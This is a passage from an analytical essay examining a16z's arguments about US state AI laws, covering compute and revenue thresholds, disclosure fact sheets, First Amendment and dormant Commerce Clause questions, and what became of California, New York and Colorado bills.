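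The main bills specified which costs to count. Had they not, a range from $1,000 to $1 billion would have made a cost cutoff unworkable. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, counted the computing used in training, priced at market rates for cloud services. Its cutoff was $100 million for a new model and $10 million for fine-tuning an existing one that the bill already covered. New York's RAISE Act, in the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, also counted computing costs, with cutoffs of $100 million for a model trained in the ordinary way and $5 million for one distilled from such a model. Neither bill would have counted Meta's research salaries toward a startup's costs. DeepSeek's distilled Llama would have fallen below these cutoffs by a factor of several hundred.

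So the post's warning that many models pass $100 million once research is included doesn't apply to the best-known laws with that cutoff. Other complaints are stronger. The New York version counted all of a developer's spending, with no time limit, and as Perault pointed out on the podcast, any startup that keeps training will eventually reach the cutoff. Appenzeller said that some had reached it within their first 12 months. He also asked what happens when two companies that have each spent $55 million merge. Large companies could avoid a cost cutoff by having another firm do part of the training, perhaps abroad, and taking back the finished model.

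### Revenue instead

They propose identifying large developers by revenue instead. A company with substantial sales has a product on the market and money for lawyers, and accountants already know how to measure revenue. Inflation would make a revenue threshold outdated, but far more slowly than faster chips would a computing threshold. Choosing the number is the difficult part, and the examples in the post differ enormously.

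A Colorado proposal would have exempted only developers with up to $5 million in revenue, and Appenzeller and Perault reasonably say it would have applied to many startups. A Texas proposal set the threshold at $100 billion. They also suggest borrowing the $550 billion threshold from the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a federal antitrust bill aimed at the largest platforms. But companies could meet that bill's threshold through either annual sales or stock market value, and the technology giants met it through market value. None of them had sales of $550 billion when senators were debating the bill, so applying that threshold to revenue alone would exempt nearly every company.

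Even a $100 billion revenue threshold is hard to defend in a law about advanced AI. When the post appeared, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had revenue close to that. Such a law would have covered Google and Microsoft but exempted these two, which were among the three or four companies with the most capable models. a16z has invested in one of the two exempted companies.

Legislators set a much lower threshold. SB 53, the disclosure law that California enacted in September 2025, imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York later adopted the same figure for the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Perault and Appenzeller largely got the kind of threshold they had asked for.

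They still had doubts about the amount. In the December episode, Appenzeller mentioned a company with only tens of employees that reached an annual run rate of $500 million after about 15 months of sales. Perault said California's SB 53 would put it in the same compliance category as Google. But a $500 million run rate would not by itself put a company in that category. SB 53 counts revenue from the previous calendar year, whereas a run rate projects a recent month or quarter over a full year. The law also covers only companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which excludes a firm that sells an application built on someone else's model. Perault also conceded that a lawmaker might tell a company with that much money to make one of its next hires a general counsel.

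The more serious objection is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory can raise a lot of money and train a very capable model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024, some of it from a16z, with no product on the market. Perault put a version of this objection to Appenzeller, who replied that nobody had given him a clear account of the threat. Appenzeller said models could work alone for a few hours at most on very simple tasks, and could only repeat information already on the internet. That was a poor description of the models even then, and the cyberattack tests of Claude Mythos Preview four months later contradicted most of it.

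His stronger arguments were that a small model fine-tuned for one dangerous subject might be worse than a big general one, and that anyone can download capable models from China. Both are arguments against compute thresholds, but they apply at least as much to revenue thresholds, and regulators can't observe revenue until after the product is on sale. Revenue helps show which developers can afford to comply with a duty, while compute helps show whose models might need one. SB 53 uses both, so a developer above the compute threshold but below $500 million in revenue avoids the heaviest duties, though it still has to report serious safety incidents.

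Perault agreed with what he said was the most common criticism of the post, that lawmakers should write good laws instead of exempting companies from bad ones. His own attempt at a good disclosure law was already public.

### What should developers have to publish?

Axios' *Little Tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025) reported on 22 April that a16z was pitching the AI Model Facts proposal to policymakers around the country. The developer of a base model would have to publish a short fact sheet with each release and correct it after learning of an important change. Startups that fine-tune someone else's model would be exempt, since they may not know how the original was trained. Perault compares the sheet to the registration record for a website's domain name. The Roadmap revised the list of required facts in December, after California had enacted its own list.

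| | AI Model Facts | Roadmap | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Languages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Period covered by training data | Cutoff date | Yes | No |
| Developer | Location of headquarters | Name | Website and a way to make contact |
| Terms | Links to terms of service | Terms or licence | Restrictions on use |
| Benchmark scores | Possibly, if well established | No | No |
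| Intended uses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Types of input and output | No | Both | Output only |
| Safety framework and risk assessments | No | No | Developers above $500 million |
| Serious safety incidents | No | No | Reported to the state |

The basic items California requires of every developer above its compute threshold are close to what a16z proposes. California and a16z disagree on the last two rows. Under SB 53, a developer above the revenue threshold must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, which results would lead it to add safeguards, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects an unreleased model from theft. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

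AI Model Facts would help someone choose a chatbot that speaks Portuguese or knows about last month's election. It wouldn't show whether the developer had tested if the model could help with a cyberattack. Perault would let developers decide whether to publish that, and he cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public statement of safety practices, as something competitors might copy. They might, but a company with bad test results has the least reason to publish them.

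The Roadmap also exempts "less powerful models" from its fact sheet but doesn't say how to measure a model's power. The obvious measures are training compute, which Perault and Appenzeller reject, and test results, which a small developer would have to pay to produce.

### The First Amendment

Perault also objects to longer disclosures because he thinks many are unconstitutional. The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that forbid it, and he relies on two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In NetChoice v. Bonta, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their products might expose children to harmful material. The judges said the state was making companies "opine on" a risk, which goes beyond reporting a fact. In X Corp. v. Bonta, the court blocked a law that made social media companies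 report twice a year on how they moderate content, including hate speech and misinformation. Perault argues that a law requiring an AI developer to predict future dangers or bias likewise forces it to express a view on a disputed subject.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, an assessment for the legal publication Lawfare, explain why so much depends on how a court classifies a disclosure. There are three standards:

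- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
- Intermediate scrutiny, from a case called Central Hudson, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The Zauderer test is the most lenient. It allows compelled commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

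The fact sheet was designed to pass the third test. Perault's premise about fixed costs also applies here, since a report that is routine for Google might be "unduly burdensome" for a seven-person company.

His reading of the two cases is sound but somewhat one-sided. As Sokhansanj and Arnold note, the X Corp. judges suggested that a state could require companies to publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies. The judges objected to making companies address the state's list of controversial topics. The Ninth Circuit has also upheld a city's rule that phone shops warn customers about radiation exposure, despite scientific disagreement about the danger, although it has rejected cancer warnings for other products. Perault heard much the same from the appellate lawyers on a16z's *AI and the First Amendment*. Paul Mezzina told him that some of California's reporting laws had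 survived in the Ninth Circuit, and William Jay thought that the weakest challenges would be those to simple government warnings, such as a notice of how long someone has been using a chatbot.

The first test for AI involves AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a general summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient test, and said xAI might still win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit. If even a factual summary of data gets this much scrutiny, Perault is right that legislators can't assume courts will uphold disclosure rules. Sokhansanj and Arnold are less pessimistic, concluding that such laws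 are "not doomed" if they require facts about products and don't force companies to adopt the government's view of contested issues.

SB 53 falls between the two Ninth Circuit cases. A developer writes its own framework and chooses its own warning signs, so the law partly requires disclosure of existing policies, which the X Corp. judges seemed willing to allow. But the state defines catastrophic risk, and the developer must publish a summary of its assessment of that risk, which seems closer to the compelled opinions at issue in NetChoice. A requirement to report an incident that has already happened should be easier to defend than the framework or summary requirements.

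### Public computing for startups

Perault also wants the government to lower startups' costs directly. His March 2025 investment blueprint, which does not include a budget, proposes a National AI Competitiveness Institute within the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute would give startups, researchers and government agencies access to cloud computing, open datasets and help with testing their models. Regional centres would offer powerful computers on site. Startups would also get vouchers, on a sliding scale by company size, to help them buy commercial cloud services.

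Perault writes that the computing and data needed for AI can overwhelm "even well-funded emerging companies". For a startup that spends $100 million on training, $1 million in compliance costs adds only 1%, so cheaper computing would help it far more than a lighter reporting rule. The same $1 million could put a company of seven that fine-tunes an open model on a small budget out of business, but the $500 million cutoff already exempts that company from the most expensive duties in California and New York. The proposed institute could reduce the remaining burden. If it offered startups cheap and reliable safety tests, they could comply with a law that required the results at much lower cost.

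## The argument from the Constitution: Congress, the states and particular state bills

In February 2025 Perault argued that Congress, not the states, should set any rules for AI models. In September 2025 he and Jai Ramaswamy made a separate claim, that many state rules on models may be unconstitutional even if Congress does nothing. Someone could agree that a single national law would be better and still think that California may write its own until Congress acts.

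### Who should write the rules

In the February post, Perault would give Congress authority over the design, construction and performance of AI models, and over liability for their content and for intellectual property infringement. Federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission would lead enforcement. The states would continue to enforce their laws on crime, consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust, and would keep control of matters such as business registration and insurance. They could also run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products for a short time under modified rules.

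His main reason is the harm a patchwork of state laws would do. He imagines a messaging app that has to work differently in Florida and California, so that it changes when a traveller crosses a state border. He writes that a startup would have to take engineers off its main product to handle such differences. He adds that if state rules slow American developers down, people will get their AI from countries such as China.

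The messaging app is an odd example because an app is a use of technology, and under Perault's own division states could still write different consumer protection and civil rights rules for it. A startup that sells hiring software nationwide would face up to 50 sets of hiring rules, whatever Congress did about models. His argument works better for models. A developer trains one model and releases it everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for people in Ohio who never voted for its legislators.

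Perault also cites the telecommunications laws of the 1930s and 1996, which helped create a national market. But in 1934 Congress set up a federal regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, and left in-state telephone service largely to the states. The laws are a good precedent for replacing state rules with federal ones, but they offer little support for removing state rules before federal ones exist.

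Defenders of state laws answer that Congress has left a gap. Perault and Ramaswamy count more than 100 AI laws enacted by the states in 2024 and none by Congress. States can also try ideas and copy what works, as New York did with California's revenue threshold. Perault likes this kind of experiment too, but mainly in areas that states have traditionally governed.

The February post also discusses a moratorium, a ban on state AI regulation for a set period. Perault took the idea from a report by a bipartisan House task force. He wrote that a pause would give researchers time to gather data on the costs and benefits of AI and of AI regulation. Researchers could learn more about AI during a pause, but they would learn much less about regulation, because they couldn't observe the effects of laws that states weren't allowed to enforce.

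### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that a state may not interfere too much with that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly bars protectionism, such as a tax that falls only on goods from other states. Perault and Ramaswamy accept that few AI bills discriminate in this way, but they argue that some burden interstate commerce too heavily or control what companies do in other states.

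Judges assess the burden with a test called Pike balancing, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). A law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The word "clearly" favours the state, because a challenger can't win just by showing that the burden is somewhat larger than the benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state, so that the boxes would identify them as Arizona fruit. The company already packed them across the border in California and would have had to build a new plant for about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the company.

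The Court's most important recent decision on the test is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in less than 24 square feet, wherever the farm was. Most of the affected farms were in other states, and the producers put the cost at up to $348 million. The producers lost five to four, but the five justices in the majority didn't all agree on the reason.

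| Question in *Ross* | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a general rule against state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere? | None | All nine |
| Can courts weigh economic costs against a benefit such as animal welfare? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Sotomayor, Kagan | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
| Had the producers alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Barrett | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |

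The producers needed five justices to agree both that the burden was substantial and that a court could weigh it. Only four did, Roberts and the three justices who joined him.

Perault and Ramaswamy get two of these positions wrong. They write that "a majority" found the burden insufficient, but only four justices did. Legal Planet's *Has the Supreme Court Declared Open Season on Interstate Commerce?* (2023) counts five who rejected that view, including Barrett, who voted for California on other grounds. This mistake weakens a16z's own argument, since more justices took the burden seriously than they suggest. They also write that Roberts's group would have invalidated the law. As the Supreme Court reporter Amy Howe explains, that group would have sent the case back for an appeals court to consider whether the burden outweighed California's interests.

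The post's treatment of laws with effects outside the state is a bigger problem. Perault and Ramaswamy describe a principle against regulating conduct elsewhere, and add that "some commentators" regard it as just one factor in Pike balancing. They don't mention that the Court addressed the question in *Ross*. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the earlier cases were about discrimination against out-of-state businesses and created no general rule against laws with effects elsewhere. He said such a rule would endanger many accepted laws, including state income taxes, which lead some people and companies to move.

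A narrower limit still applies to laws that directly regulate transactions with no real connection to the state. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a 2025 appeals court decision against a Minnesota drug-pricing law that controlled prices for sales outside Minnesota. That decision supports their argument most when a state tries to regulate a developer whose model never reaches its residents, and much less when people in the state are using the model.

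Their best support in *Ross* comes from Roberts. The law firm Venable's *Could Texas Ban the Sale of Union-Made Goods?* (2023) reads Roberts's opinion as suggesting that a challenge should at least survive a motion to dismiss if the law has sweeping effects on an interconnected national market. The market for AI models fits that description well. But Roberts also distinguished harm to the interstate market from harm to individual firms. Perault's usual complaint, that compliance hurts startups more than Google, concerns individual firms unless he can show that losing startups raises prices or lowers quality across the country.

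### What the three measures required

Perault and Ramaswamy apply these ideas to three measures. California's AB 1018 covered automated systems that make or guide important decisions about people. It would have required developers to evaluate their systems for unequal effects on different groups, undergo outside audits and put an employee in charge of compliance. LAist reported that it would also have required businesses and government agencies to tell people when they used such systems to decide on apartment leases, school admissions, hiring or firing.

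The version of New York's RAISE Act before the governor in September 2025 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety protocol, describe their testing and put safeguards in place against critical harm, such as mass deaths. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

Colorado's SB 205, enacted in 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems used for decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. Developers and the companies that used their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment that disfavours people because of race, sex or another protected trait.

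### Do they regulate the whole country?

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that California's AB 1018 and Colorado's SB 205 contain no language limiting them to their own states. They write that a developer in Washington State that never did business in California could be liable under AB 1018. They read too much into the bill's silence, because California courts presume that state laws don't apply to conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly says so. They are wrong about SB 205, which defined a developer as a person "doing business in this state" and defined the consumers it protected as Colorado residents.

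Their point about New York is stronger. The RAISE Act covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If a Seattle company published a model and somebody else built it into a service for New Yorkers, the Seattle company might have to follow New York's rules even if it had never had a customer there.

Open-source developers have the best case under *Ross*. The pork producers could change all their farms, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there. A developer that publishes its model for download has no practical way to withdraw it from one state. It can write a licence that forbids use in New York, but it can't control the people who copy, modify and share the files. It can't give New York a separate version either, since anyone there can download the version meant for Texas.

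The justices who ruled against the pork producers might answer that publishing a model is a business choice, and that the Constitution doesn't protect a firm's preferred way of operating. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that the Biden and Trump administrations both supported open-source AI. That shows political support, but judges would need to see a burden on commerce. A better reply is that some developers might stop publishing models anywhere, so people in every state would lose access to them. The likelihood of that depends on what the law requires. A developer can fairly easily publish one safety protocol for the whole country, but a ban on release in New York would in practice stop an open release everywhere.

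The post also argues that AI companies can't pass compliance costs on to customers because the leading models have free versions, so "there is simply no price to raise." But the same companies sell subscriptions and charge businesses for access, and they could raise those prices. The argument fits much better for small developers that give their models away, though the RAISE Act's $100 million training-cost cutoff would have exempted most of them.

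### Safety benefits

On local benefits, the other half of the Pike test, Perault and Ramaswamy write that neither AB 1018 nor the RAISE Act contains "a single provision that strengthens protections against unsafe or harmful use of AI". In their view, the bills only impose procedures, which a malicious developer could follow while still selling something dangerous. They also suggest that making small developers assess catastrophic risks could take staff away from fixing more ordinary safety problems, but they offer no evidence of how often this happens.

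Their own description of the RAISE Act contradicts the claim about protections. They quote its requirement for safeguards against critical harm, and later warn that a developer could be "barred from releasing" a dangerous open-source model. A law that can block a release does much more than require paperwork. It might still be a bad law, for example if nobody can judge the danger reliably, but it would directly target unsafe AI.

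AB 1018 had direct protections too. The Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) lists rights to correct information and appeal decisions among the earlier version's provisions. The bill's sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wanted developers to test for bias before it affected people, according to her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025). Civil rights law already covers such bias, as Perault says, but a rejected tenant who doesn't know software scored her application is unlikely to bring a case.

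Perault and Ramaswamy's most striking figure for AB 1018 also doesn't support an argument under Pike balancing, which considers burdens on interstate commerce. A legislative fiscal summary warned that the bill might cost local government agencies in California hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That would have been a good reason for Californians to oppose the bill, but the cost would fall on agencies within the state.

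### What became of them

Bauer-Kahan paused AB 1018 in September 2025 for talks with Governor Newsom and more than 70 opponents. Legislators narrowed the bill in August 2026, but it failed to pass the Senate before the session ended, according to the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which had opposed it.

California will still regulate automated decisions under state privacy rules that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Businesses that let software replace human judgment in decisions such as hiring and lending will have to notify people and, in many cases, offer an opt-out or a human appeal. The rules exempt companies below all three of the privacy law's thresholds, one of which is about $28 million in annual revenue.

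New York enacted a revised RAISE Act. Developers above the law's revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The threshold removes most of the danger that Perault and Ramaswamy described for startups.

Colorado's law came closest to a test in court. xAI, which was already fighting California's training-data law, sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, arguing that SB 205 violated the Commerce Clause, free speech, due process and equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, but its complaint was about equal protection, arguing that companies would have to adjust their systems by race or sex to avoid liability. Three days later, at the parties' request, a magistrate judge paused the case and barred Colorado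 from enforcing the law or any replacement passed that session. The pause lasts until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, which xAI doesn't have to file until the state has finished its rules. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser* shows no such request or ruling by mid-November 2026.

Meanwhile Colorado replaced SB 205 before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes its other provisions. From January 2027, developers must document a system's intended uses, training data and known limits. Companies that use the system must notify people, explain unfavourable decisions and let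 people ask for a human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation before suing.

These duties apply mainly to decisions about people, so they come closer to regulating use than SB 205 did. But the Colorado law has no exemption for small organizations, as Zweifel-Keegan points out. Startups may find it more burdensome than the RAISE Act, which regulates development but applies to almost none of them.

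### What do judges know about costs and benefits?

In April 2026, days after xAI sued, Ramaswamy and Perault published *The Evidence Gap*. They argue that *Pike* balancing requires judges to compare costs and benefits when the record "rarely contains systematic data on either side". They trace the problem to *Pike*, where the Court called Arizona's interest "minimal" without explaining how to measure it. They add that judges don't know how far costs must exceed benefits for a burden to be "clearly excessive", and ask whether $3 or $4 in costs for each $1 of benefits would be enough if $2 isn't.

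They want legislators to publish an evidence statement with every state AI bill, estimating the compliance costs, how common the harm is and how much the law would reduce it, and explaining why cheaper alternatives wouldn't work. After the law took effect, a government office would check every six to twelve months whether the estimates were accurate. Companies could report their costs anonymously through a federal website. The White House office that reviews federal regulations would analyse state laws that the attorney general or commerce secretary considered too burdensome. State attorneys general would report on benefits within their state and on costs from other states' laws. Judges would get training in economics.

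This is a sensible programme, and Colorado shows why it is needed. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Jordan Crenshaw (2026) complained for the US Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no quantitative estimate of what its draft rules would cost businesses. The Chamber lobbies for business, but legislators and judges could both use such an estimate.

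The programme also undermines the September post, which says that many state AI laws impose outside costs that "far outweigh local benefits". Nobody could know that without the data that *The Evidence Gap* says is missing. The post's figures were the estimate for California's own agencies and the GDPR study, which was about a European privacy law, not a state AI law. Elsewhere in the post, Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that costs "may" outweigh benefits, which is all their evidence supports.

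Missing data usually helps the state in court. A challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive, so a company that can't measure it will probably lose. Ramaswamy and Perault worry that costly laws will survive for this reason. They also admit that courts might strike down useful laws because nobody has documented the benefits, and that a good record could make some laws harder to challenge.

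Some of the proposed evidence would come from interested parties. Companies that dislike a law have the most reason to report high costs, and anonymous reports would be hard to check. The White House would be analysing state laws while the Justice Department was suing over them. Evidence of benefits depends partly on developers disclosing dangerous failures, which California and New York now require in serious cases.

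Better data wouldn't settle every case either. In *Ross*, Gorsuch compared Pike balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Economists might put a value on the cyberattacks a safety law prevents, but it's harder to put one on fair treatment in hiring. If Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett treated discrimination as they treated animal welfare, a challenge to a law like SB 205 would need votes from five of the other six justices who decided *Ross*. Two of those six, Sotomayor and Kagan, thought the pork producers' burden was too small.

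### Preemption in Washington

Congress could make the constitutional question much less important by passing a preemption law. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration still needed judges or Congress. Its intervention in the xAI case was the first federal attempt to overturn a state AI law under the order, according to National Law Review. In July 2026, a new federal proposal against state AI laws cited Colorado's as an example (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state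 AI laws over ideology*), although the state had repealed it two months earlier.

The White House followed the order with a framework for national AI legislation in March 2026. By early December, Congress had not enacted that framework or the Great American AI Act, another proposal for a national law.

The newest bills in Congress conflict with Perault's division of powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All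 three would leave stronger state laws in force, so developers could face federal rules on top of California's and New York's.
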